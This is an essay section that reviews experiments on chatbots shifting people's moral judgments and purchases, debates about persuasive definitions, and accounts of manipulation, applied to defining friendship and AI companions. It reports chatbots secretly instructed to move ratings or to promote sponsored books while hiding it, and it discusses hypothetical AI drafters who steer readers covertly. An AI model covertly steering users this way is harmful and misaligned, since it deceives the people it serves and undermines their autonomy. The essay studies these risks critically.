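Experience should help people resist the framing most when it has forced them to make the relevant comparison. Someone who has spent a year visiting a sick friend has found out how much they will give when they get little in return, and three lines about comfort are unlikely to change that. But the same person may never have asked whether attentive replies count as giving when they require no sacrifice from the giver. If the drafter defines reciprocity so that they do count, that may be the first answer this person has considered.

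## How far can AI systems move people's moral judgments?

A reader who has never considered whether attentive replies count as giving may accept the first answer a drafter offers. If the drafter is an AI system, it can discuss the case, answer objections and bring up new considerations for as long as the reader continues the conversation. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether conversations with a chatbot change moral judgments, and both reported changes that were still present two weeks later.

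### Arguing from a principle

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from the language model GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they do. The other reasoned from utilitarian principles, which hold that the right act is the one that does most for overall wellbeing.

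In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, so the two principles conflict. In the other half it doesn't, so both principles reject the act. Each person gets two scores from a comparison of the two halves. Someone who accepts harm only when it brings a greater benefit has a high utilitarian score, and someone who rejects it in both halves has a high deontological score.

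Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principle and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on the deontological score and d = 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These scores resemble the weights in a decomposition more than most measures of moral judgment do, because they reflect how much a person cares about avoiding harm and how much about the outcome.

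The main weakness is that people judged the same 20 dilemmas they discussed. Lyu and colleagues think the lasting effect shows that people internalized the arguments, but some participants may have remembered what they decided about each case. Testing people on new dilemmas at the two-week stage would have shown whether they applied the principle to other cases. The first experiment also had no group without a chatbot.

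The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot had higher deontological scores (d = 0.77), and those who talked to the utilitarian one had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67). Everyone then rated 11 policies the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by strengthening people's deontological inclination, made them less willing to vote for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind.

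That estimate depends on the chatbot changing the inclination and the inclination changing the vote. Random assignment supports only the first step, since people who firmly reject harm may oppose these policies for other reasons. The evidence that the chatbots changed views on new cases is therefore weaker than the evidence about the dilemmas.

### Stressing one set of considerations

The other experiment is smaller but closer to the choice of components. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After four of the ratings, participants discussed the act for five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. After the other four, they chatted about something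 neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. After each chat, they rated the act again.

If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by bringing up mitigating factors, such as the person's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the consequences could be undone. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it with aggravating factors, such as foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role and how many people the act affected. It was meant to do this mostly through questions and comparisons, without revealing which way it was trying to move the rating.

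| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter shift of 1.25 points is about 16% of the scale. Suppose reciprocity has a weight of 0.6, and a chatbot raises a reader's score for the AI companion's reciprocity by that much, from 0.1 to about 0.26. The companion's total would rise from 0.42 to 0.51, enough to pass. A change the size of the lenient shift, about 6% of the scale, would raise the total only to 0.46.

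Teng and colleagues report large standardised effects, from d = 0.74 to 1.58 just after the conversation. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings at the two later points did not differ significantly. (The largest follow-up effect is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results.)

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by splitting the neutral-chat ratings into high and low ones. Neither kind moved significantly during the session, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. But by the follow-up the high ratings had fallen without any persuasion, so drift may account for some of the effect's apparent persistence. The neutral chats were also about other subjects, so we can't tell whether five minutes of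 even-handed discussion would also have moderated people's first reactions.

Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice a chatbot steering the conversation and still like it.

The chatbot had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the person. The overall shift was small just after the conversations and had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality. If so, a chatbot that changes which acts people call harmful may do little to change their views on how to respond to harm.

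### Facts in quantity

Larger studies of political persuasion show more clearly what makes chatbots persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models moved people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points (27% more) when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than a point.

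The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the conditions. The most persuasive models also became less accurate when told to use facts. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with these instructions, compared with 78% with others. But false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

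The best evidence that the number of claims matters comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. But when the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

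Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more, and their data can't decide between them. Each would mean something different for a decomposition:

- Each new claim may add a little to the case. Splitting "what a person gets" into comfort, company and advice should then do little, because it adds almost no information.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. A drafter could then gain agreement by adding components until most readers find one they care about.
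- People may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. Splitting would then help even if the new lines said nothing new.

The effects fade, but they last long enough for a group to adopt a definition and write it into its rules. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

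### Why choosing facts resembles choosing components

A chatbot that made only true claims could probably still persuade people by choosing the ones that favour its side. In the comparison with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

People who break a value into parts make a similar choice. Friendship includes comfort, company and advice, but also loyalty, sacrifice and shared history. If a drafter lists only the first three, a reader who checks each item will find nothing false. Teng and colleagues' instructions contain two sets of considerations that almost amount to two ways of breaking down wrongness. One covers harm, duty and the number of people affected, and the other covers motive, pressure and whether the damage can be undone. Most people would probably accept every item in both, yet the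 chatbot used one set to make judgments stricter and the other to make them more lenient.

A decomposition may also persuade less than a conversation, because it usually has only a handful of lines and cannot answer objections. In the 2025 study, having a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. In the same study, models instructed to use moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own values, were less persuasive than models instructed only to be persuasive. This result counts against the idea that naming the right values is especially powerful.

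On the other hand, once people accept a component of a value, it applies to every later case, whereas an argument about a single case has to be made again for the next one. A drafter who persuades readers that "attentive replies" are a form of reciprocity does not have to argue separately for each new chatbot.

### When people know, and when they don't

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines a lower-stakes choice but varies how open the persuasion was. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A randomly selected fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as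 promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
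| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not significant. This result is discouraging for disclosure as a safeguard. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, apparently because it had to hold back. It still had a large effect, though, and few people could tell which books it had promoted.

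Participants were about as likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar, whichever version they used. This suggests they were not just going along with the chatbot. It doesn't show that they chose well, because a person can be happy with a book without knowing that a better one had a dull description.

The two tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing those books flatly. The models praised the sponsored books lavishly in nearly every case, so the study could not show whether praise made a difference. The models also decided when to use each tactic, so the associations may not be causal. Still, they fit the fault-tree results, in which people failed to make up for branches that the diagram left out. A drafter who wants the AI companion to pass could praise what it gives people, but a brief, unenthusiastic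 line on reciprocity might work better.

The neutral chatbot listed the sponsored books first but did nothing else to promote them, and people chose them only slightly more often than chance. This is a reason to doubt that order has a large effect when nobody argues for the items at the top, although people were choosing between books rather than parts of a value.

### Agreement and action

A chatbot that changes people's attitudes doesn't necessarily get them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. In the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between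 the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other.

These correlations are imprecise because they cover only eight conditions. With so few, a correlation has to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship. The difference in which strategies worked is more convincing. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did.

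If this holds for value concepts, someone who comes to agree that an AI companion is a friend may still not treat it as one. Conversely, someone who already half believes it may start to rely on the companion more after a conversation that barely changes their stated view.

### The drafter's own verdicts

An AI system's own view of a case, if it has one, also depends on how someone asks about it.

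van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models everyday conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models had to say who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They could also decline to decide. When the researchers repeated an identical question, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in about 8% of cases. Small changes to the question did more:

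- Asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts.
- Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model, changed 22.5%.
- Removing the instructions and letting the model reply freely changed 55%.

When the models could reply freely, the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models act as moral judges largely because of how the question is set up, which they call moral scaffolding. The 55% figure is the least certain, because another AI model had to sort the free replies into verdicts, and human annotators agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample. They agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator at all.

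The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. However, even four models designed to think at length before answering changed their verdicts in 19.4% of cases.

The verdicts changed most often when the model had first blamed everyone or no one, and people probably find those cases hard too. These were all judgments of blame, so applying the result to friendship is a guess. But someone who asks "Is my AI companion a friend, and why?" may get a different verdict from someone who asks first for the parts of friendship and then for a verdict, and neither would know this from a single answer.

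### The drafter's own criteria

Developers often have one model judge another's answers against a list of criteria, and increasingly a model writes the list as well. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about these model-written lists by comparing them with lists that people wrote. The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about subjects such as coding, science and safety, with human judgments of which answer in each pair was better. Human annotators who had not seen the answers wrote a few yes-or-no criteria for each request.

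Seven models chose the better answer 47% to 60% of the time with their own criteria and 73% to 85% of the time with the human ones. Guessing would give 50%. Generating more lists of criteria did not close the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also compared model-generated criteria with human ones, one by one. Five methods for generating the lists recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. To meet the human criteria, an answer had to point out the missing rate, but the model's criteria favoured an answer that assumed 3% and did the calculation.

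Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which may be too harsh, since a criterion the annotators did not think of could still be a good one. The comparison also somewhat favours the human lists, because people supplied both the criteria and the judgments that count as correct. The researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

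Even so, the results are a reason for caution about decompositions. If a model's list of the parts of friendship missed half of what people would have included, the fault-tree evidence suggests that many readers would not notice. Long lists could also be a problem. Three of the five methods produced 13 to 15 criteria on average, while most human lists had four to six. If a reader gave every line similar weight, the extra lines would reduce the weight given to the ones that matter, whether or not anyone intended this.

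### The experiment that is missing

Most of the systems in these studies were told to persuade, and some were told to hide that they were doing so. People who ask for help defining friendship usually give no such instruction. The effects are therefore better evidence of what an AI drafter could do if told to persuade than of what an ordinary request is likely to produce.

A system can influence people without being told to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their comparison with experts, cite studies suggesting that ordinary conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views. Teng and colleagues mention research by Williams-Ceci and colleagues on AI writing assistants, which is closer to drafting. It found that assistants with a built-in bias shifted users' attitudes on social issues even when users were warned about the bias. The RubricBench results also show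 that a model's criteria can differ a good deal from people's even when nobody is trying to slant them.

These studies measured agreement with political statements, ratings of wrongness, purchases and signatures. None measured which cases people count as instances of a value. A limited search found no experiments that gave people different AI-drafted breakdowns of a value and then recorded which cases they included.

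Teachers' use of AI to draft marking schemes is a fairly close example of an AI system breaking a value into parts for people. *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026) describes tools that draft a scheme and let the teacher change its criteria, wording and emphasis. Researchers could give two groups of teachers different drafts for the same assignment, let them edit freely, and compare which borderline essays they pass. If the groups passed different essays, the first draft would have influenced what they counted as good work, even though they could change any part of it.

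## What separates a clarification from a persuasive definition?

Anyone who drafts a marking scheme has to decide what makes an essay good, and any definite answer will suit some essays better than others. That can't be a fault in itself, or nobody could clarify a value. But some definitions do little more than attach an approving word to whatever the definer already favours, and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about how to recognise them.

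### Stevenson on "culture"

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson named the persuasive definition in a 1938 essay. Oya (2021), in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson*, credits him as the first to identify it clearly.

Stevenson distinguishes a word's conceptual meaning (called "descriptive" in later work), which concerns what hearers come to believe, from its emotive meaning, which concerns what they come to feel. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new conceptual meaning without substantially changing its emotive meaning, with the conscious or unconscious purpose of redirecting people's attitudes.

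Stevenson's main example is the word "culture" in an imaginary community. At first, "cultured" just meant widely read and familiar with the arts. People admired these qualities and spoke of them admiringly, until the word itself aroused admiration. They also began to apply the word loosely to people who had only some of the qualities, so its conceptual meaning became vague. Then someone who valued reading and museums only as ways of developing the imagination announced that the "real" meaning of culture was imaginative sensitivity. Nobody had used the word in exactly that sense before, but it was already so vague that the change seemed natural. Those who accepted the new definition came to admire imaginative people more and well-read people less.

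Stevenson held that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe facts, but his account of persuasive definitions doesn't depend on this. As Oya points out, it requires only that a word's evaluative force can remain when its factual meaning changes.

"Friend" can be redefined in the same way, because it is a warm word with a vague meaning. Suppose one drafter writes that true friendship is being there whenever someone needs you. An AI companion that answers at three in the morning qualifies, while an old friend who turns the phone off at night may not. Another drafter writes that true friendship is giving something up for someone else, which the companion never does. Each drafter treats one thing people value in their friends as the whole of friendship, while keeping the warmth of the word. According to Stevenson, "true" and "real" are often signs of a persuasive definition, because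 they encourage people to accept the new meaning.

People can easily miss the persuasion in a definition they agree with. In 1944 Stevenson retold the culture example as a dialogue. A says that a man with little education lacks culture, and B replies that the man has imaginative sensitivity and originality, which are true culture. Stevenson describes only B as trying to change the other speaker's attitude. ICAR's *Definition (4)*, an online entry from a French research laboratory, objects that A is trying to influence B just as much, with a definition that seems self-evident because it is traditional. The drafter whose definition of friendship excludes AI companions has the same advantage, since that definition is also traditional.

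Facts may not settle a dispute between people who define a value differently. Stevenson imagines two people arguing about whether a law is just. One uses "just" to mean that the law has consequences A and B, and the other uses it to mean that the law has B and C. If the law has A and B but not C, the first person can truly call it just and the second can truly call it unjust. They still disagree, because one wants people to approve of the law and the other doesn't.

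Two people can agree that the companion offers constant availability and attentive replies but not sacrifice, and still disagree about whether it is a friend. Evidence can still help indirectly, by showing a component's other effects. For instance, if constant availability turned out to make people impatient with their other friends, someone who had defined friendship by it might change their mind.

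A word may lose its warmth when it is redefined. Aberdein (2006) argues in *Raising the Tone* that definers often present a word's tone as unchanged when they have no control over it and haven't considered what will happen to it. If people came to call every attentive chatbot a friend, "friend" might lose some of the warmth that made the definition attractive.

### Which persuasion to reject

Stevenson did not think a definition should be condemned just because it was persuasive. Some nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was not a poet, which was true only in their own narrow sense of "poet". But they may have been pointing out real differences between Pope's work and Shakespeare's or Milton's that readers had overlooked. Similarly, a definition of friendship that requires sacrifice could remind people of something they care about.

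The philosopher Richard Robinson was much harsher, calling persuasive definition "at best a mistake and at worst a lie" (quoted in Pruś and Aberdein, 2022, *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*). He objected that people change what they value while thinking they are correcting a factual error. Stevenson had anticipated this objection in 1944, writing that the practical question is "not whether to reject persuasion, but which persuasion to reject", and answering that question requires a criterion.

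Burgess-Jackson (1995), in *Rape and Persuasive Definition*, defends definitions that clarify a vague but emotionally charged word. Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, sets out the proposed test. A vague word has clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases. A persuasive definition is illegitimate if it excludes a clear case or includes a clear non-case. It may settle borderline cases, but only if an independent theory supports how it settles them.

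This rules out some decompositions of friendship, such as the one with four equally weighted lines that counted the singer's fan as a friend and the sick friend as a stranger. It doesn't settle the borderline case of the companion. A theory of friendship as comfort would support including the companion, while one based on mutual loyalty would support leaving it out.

The test also seems too strict in some cases. For a long time, the law in many countries defined rape so that a husband could not commit it against his wife. Forced sex within marriage was then a clear non-case in law, so the test would count the reformers' wider definition as illegitimate. Most people now think the reformers were right. Burgess-Jackson could reply that the ordinary word was vaguer than the legal one. But the objection to moving clear cases is that doing so is deceptive, and the reformers were open about what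 they were changing.

Aberdein thinks the test is too lenient in other cases. Burgess-Jackson's main example is a radical feminist definition on which intercourse is rape unless the woman initiated it out of her own desire. Critics called this an illegitimate persuasive definition, and Burgess-Jackson disagrees. Aberdein objects that a new theory can turn a clear non-case into a disputed one. The definer then benefits from vagueness they created, and only definitions with no theory behind them fail the test.

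We could count a definition as a clarification only if the word was already unclear, but that test excludes too much. Aberdein's counterexample is a remark attributed to Gandhi, that something is a victory only if the defeated do not hate the victor afterwards. "Victory" wasn't obviously unclear before, yet the remark seems acceptable because listeners can see what argument it suggests.

Aberdein therefore proposes a different criterion. The definer has to make clear which theory the definition comes from, and justify the change in a way the listener can follow, even if the listener rejects it. This includes explaining why the new sense should use the old word instead of an invented one. It helps if the definition keeps some core of the old meaning. A definition offered in passing needs less defence than one that a whole argument depends on.

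On this view, people can legitimately offer the radical feminist definition if they keep explaining it, but not if listeners reasonably take "rape" in its usual sense and the speaker benefits from the confusion. That seems better than approving or condemning the definition outright, but it makes legitimacy depend on the setting. A decomposition of friendship may be legitimate when it comes with two pages of reasons, and misleading once somebody copies its components into a school's rules without those reasons. The appeal to a core meaning is also less useful for friendship, because people disagree about, among other things, whether sacrifice belongs to the core.

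### Treating a definition as an argument

Walton argues in *Persuasive Definitions and Public Policy Arguments* that we should judge a definition by the purpose it is meant to serve in a particular conversation, and treat a persuasive definition as a kind of argument. The audience can then ask critical questions, offer a rival definition or argue for keeping the existing one.

Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, identify two arguments inside a persuasive definition. For the AI companion, the argument from classification would be that it replies attentively, so it is a friend. The argument from values would be that friends deserve loyalty, so the companion does too. Someone could accept the first argument and reject the second, but this is hard to do while the word "friend" is used for both.

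Pruś and Aberdein build on Walton's approach more than they dispute it. They call a definition persuasive if someone puts it forward to support a controversial claim and an alternative definition exists. They then offer four rules:

- Treat a definition used in a discussion as an argument.
- Put the burden of proof on the definer.
- Require a sufficient reason for replacing the existing meaning.
- Ask whether the setting allows persuasive definitions at all. An election campaign may, for example, when a contract does not.

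In one of Walton's cases, US President George H. W. Bush introduced a definition of "wetland" that left out some wetlands so that investors could develop the land. The definition served that purpose very well, but the rules also require a sufficient reason for it. The wish to build on a wetland may be a reason to permit building there, but it is not a reason to think that the land isn't a wetland. Similarly, the comfort an AI companion gives lonely people may be a good reason to offer them one, but more argument is needed to show that it is a friend.

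The burden of proof is less helpful when existing usage does not cover the new case. With the wetlands, critics could defend the old definition and wait for a reason to abandon it. The ordinary meaning of "friend" developed before anyone could talk to a chatbot. A person who excludes the companion may therefore be extending that meaning as much as someone who includes it, in which case both need to justify their definitions.

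### Carnap's standards

A drafter might hope to avoid this dispute by following standards from science. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap gave four standards for doing it well:

- Similarity. People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are acceptable.
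- Exactness. The new concept has explicit rules of use.
- Fruitfulness. It helps people state many general truths, such as scientific laws.
- Simplicity. It is as simple as the other three standards allow.

Carnap's example is the biologist's concept of a fish, which leaves out whales. It differs from the old everyday concept but is more fruitful, because the animals it still covers have more in common.

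Two decompositions of friendship can meet these standards about equally well and still classify the companion differently. Suppose both require that a person values the relationship. The response definition also requires that each side replies attentively to the other, while the sacrifice definition requires that each would give something up for the other.

| Relationship | Response definition | Sacrifice definition |
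|---|---|---|
| Close friends | friendship | friendship |
| A friend with a long illness | friendship | friendship |
| A singer and a fan | not friendship | not friendship |
| A dead author and a devoted reader | not friendship | not friendship |
| A therapist and a client | friendship | not friendship |
| Tennis partners who enjoy each other's company but would never help each other move house | friendship | not friendship |
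| A person and an AI companion | friendship | not friendship |

Each definition has one awkward result among the familiar cases. Most people would probably say the therapist is not a friend and the tennis partners are, so the two definitions are about equally close to the ordinary concept. They are also equally simple, and each contains one phrase that needs to be more precise ("replies attentively" and "give something up").

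That leaves fruitfulness, which depends on what people want the concept for. The response definition might be more useful to a psychologist studying loneliness, and the sacrifice definition to one studying who cares for people when they are ill. Scientists can keep both concepts under different names. So can anyone else, but they will still have to decide which kind of relationship deserves the loyalty they now give to friends, and Carnap did not intend his standards to answer that.

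Philosophers now call the assessment and improvement of concepts conceptual engineering. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) opens with a survey of possible defects in concepts, some of which get in the way of reasoning or theory, while others undermine moral or political values. A drafter who wants to improve "friendship" has to decide which kind of defect matters most, which is partly a question of values.

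### Does every definition persuade?

If such standards can't remove values from the choice, perhaps every definition is persuasive. Macagno and Walton attribute this view to the communication scholar Edward Schiappa, who thinks anyone who accepts a definition also accepts a way of seeing and evaluating the world. Calling American action against Cuba a "quarantine", for example, presents it as a sort of medical treatment rather than an act of war.

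Pruś and Aberdein reply that almost any definition could be persuasive in some setting, but that many, such as the definition of a full English breakfast, are not persuasive in fact. They say the term would no longer be useful if it applied to every definition. Stretching it may also be unfair. Burgess-Jackson notes that "persuasive definition" itself expresses disapproval, so people who apply it to harmless redefinitions are doing what they complain about.

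The breakfast example is less reassuring about value concepts, because a word like "friend" or "harm" already carries approval or disapproval. Any definition that settles a disputed case will tend to direct those feelings towards the case or away from it. Stevenson still doesn't count a definition as persuasive if its main purpose is to classify and the definer doesn't suggest that theirs is the only legitimate classification. For example, a researcher might define a "friend" as anyone a participant messages every week, and be just as willing to call that person a "regular contact".

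The claim is close to true for definitions that settle a disputed case, but those definitions aren't all equally bad. Walton, drawing on another scholar's account of Stevenson, lists four conditions for a persuasive definition to be effective, one of which is that naive listeners don't notice the change of meaning. A drafter can keep the change from going unnoticed by stating it: "This definition counts attentive replies as giving, even when they require no sacrifice. It therefore includes AI companions, which many people would exclude." If the drafter adds a reason, the definition is still an attempt to persuade, but readers can see what they would be agreeing to and which component to reject if they disagree.

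Openness doesn't guarantee that readers will respond to the reasons instead of the word. One partial check is to describe the case without the word "friend". A reader might consider a program that answers attentively at any hour and gives up nothing to do so, and ask whether they owe it any loyalty. If they think they owe it loyalty only when someone calls it a friend, they are probably responding to the word.

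## When does steering someone's endorsement become manipulation?

Describing the AI companion without the word "friend" doesn't tell a reader why the drafter chose particular components and weights over others that fit ordinary friendships equally well. Most philosophical accounts of manipulation depend on facts such as the drafter's reasons, which the reader usually can't see.

### Four drafters and one page

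Suppose a drafter hands over a page that weights what a person gets from a relationship at 0.6 and reciprocity at 0.4, with a few true remarks about each. The AI companion passes at these weights. It would fail if the weights were swapped, though the results for familiar cases would stay the same.

Four drafters could produce this page:

- The open drafter adds a note, which explains that the swapped weights fit ordinary friendships just as well and would exclude the companion. The note also gives the drafter's reasons for preferring 0.6.
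- The habitual drafter always breaks relationships down like this and has never thought about AI companions.
- The testing drafter writes ten drafts, tries them on simulated users and keeps the one that most of them accept. It has no stake in whether the companion passes.
- The commissioned drafter works for the company that sells the companion, and looks for components and weights that let it pass.

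None of them says anything false. Apart from the open drafter's note, the reader gets the same page each time.

### Five accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, matters little for a written page, but five other accounts bear on the drafters:

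- Hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulating people means influencing them in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.
- Trickery. In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, for instance, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The ideals that count are the manipulator's own.
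- Bypassing reflection. For the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate.
- Carelessness. According to Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, manipulators are people who don't choose their method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person.
- Covert non-cooperation. D'Ambrosio (2026), in *A theory of manipulative speech*, holds that manipulative speakers pursue their own goals at the audience's expense while making sure that they appear cooperative.

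None of these accounts was written with decompositions in mind, so the verdicts below are inferences:

| Drafter | Hidden influence | Trickery | Bypassing reflection | Carelessness | Covert non-cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | no | no | no | no | no |
| Habitual | no | no | partly | yes, read literally | no |
| Testing | yes | probably not | partly | yes | depends on its goal |
| Commissioned | yes | yes, unless sincere | partly | yes | yes, unless it declares its interest |

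The commissioned drafter fares worst, but it has a defence under two of the accounts. If it believes that the companion is a friend and that 0.6 is the right weight, it isn't trying to cause what it sees as a mistake, so it isn't manipulating the reader on Noggle's account. Some philosophers instead judge mistakes by an objective standard. The drafter may have a defence there too, because the reader's firm judgments about friendship may not fully settle the weight, in which case there is no single correct weight for the reader to get wrong.

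A better charge of trickery is that the bare page may well lead a reader to conclude that the ordinary meaning of friendship settles the weight. A drafter who knows that it doesn't, and is happy for the reader to think it does, encourages a false belief even if there is no correct weight.

The other defence is to declare an interest. If the page says that the makers of the companion paid for it, the drafter is no longer posing as a neutral helper, so the page isn't manipulative on D'Ambrosio's account. It might still be on Klenk's. Klenk counts a politician as manipulative for giving sound arguments for protecting the environment purely because voters care about it.

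Klenk also says that a marketer can put up a poster about a medicine's real benefits without caring about readers' goals, and not be manipulating them. It is hard to see why the politician is manipulating people and the marketer isn't, since both presumably chose true reasons because true reasons work. The difference would have to be what each would have done if giving reasons had stopped working, and an observer can seldom tell that.

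### The drafter who keeps what works

The accounts disagree most about the testing drafter. If manipulation is hidden influence, this drafter manipulates, because the reader can't tell that there were nine other drafts or that this one was chosen for being agreeable. But Noggle's account requires the drafter to be trying to make the reader fall short of some ideal, and the testing drafter has no opinion about the right weight.

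On D'Ambrosio's account, whether steering is manipulation depends on the drafter's goal. People who ask for a decomposition want help thinking about the value. If the drafter only wants them to accept a draft, and presents the draft they are most likely to accept as its best description of friendship, it is pursuing its own goal while pretending to help. If it treats acceptance as a sign that a draft is useful, it is trying to cooperate but doing it badly.

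For Klenk, the testing drafter is a clear case of manipulation. Klenk's main test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the other person. The testing drafter would have kept the most popular draft whether it won by explaining friendship well or by sounding warm, so the test counts against choosing drafts by how many people agree with them. It does allow choosing them by how well people understand them. For example, a textbook publisher who tries ten explanations on students, and scores them by how well the students then solve new problems, would reject an explanation that revealed nothing.

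Testing for agreement may also reward vagueness. *Manipulative underspecification* describes how speakers can deliberately leave their meaning open to gain acceptance, or the appearance of it. Simulated users who think friends make sacrifices would accept a component such as "being there for each other", and so would those who think friends answer messages, but the two groups would still disagree about how the companion should behave.

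Klenk writes about people, but researchers could apply the counterfactual test to an AI system without first deciding whether the system has intentions. They could add a draft that is popular but gives readers no reasons, and see whether the system keeps it. Klenk suggests that causal models could help identify manipulation in a similar way. Under accounts that require an intention, researchers would need to find one in the system, or else in the developers who set up the test.

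Klenk's account is less convincing about the habitual drafter, who would have used the same components even if those components had revealed nothing. Read literally, the definition makes this drafter a manipulator, but someone who writes a page thoughtlessly, with no interest in the outcome, just seems sloppy. Klenk allows for unintentional manipulation, but has in mind people who sulk or charm because they badly want to get their way. Klenk also separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong, and so could call the drafter a manipulator without blaming them.

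As it stands, Sunstein's definition gives the same result for the habitual, testing and commissioned drafters, because all three give the reader the same page and so engage the reader's reflection equally. The reader can see and question the weights, but nothing on the page indicates that swapping them would reverse the verdict. Whether that is "sufficient" engagement is a value judgment, so the definition leaves much of the question open.

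### Which account should we use?

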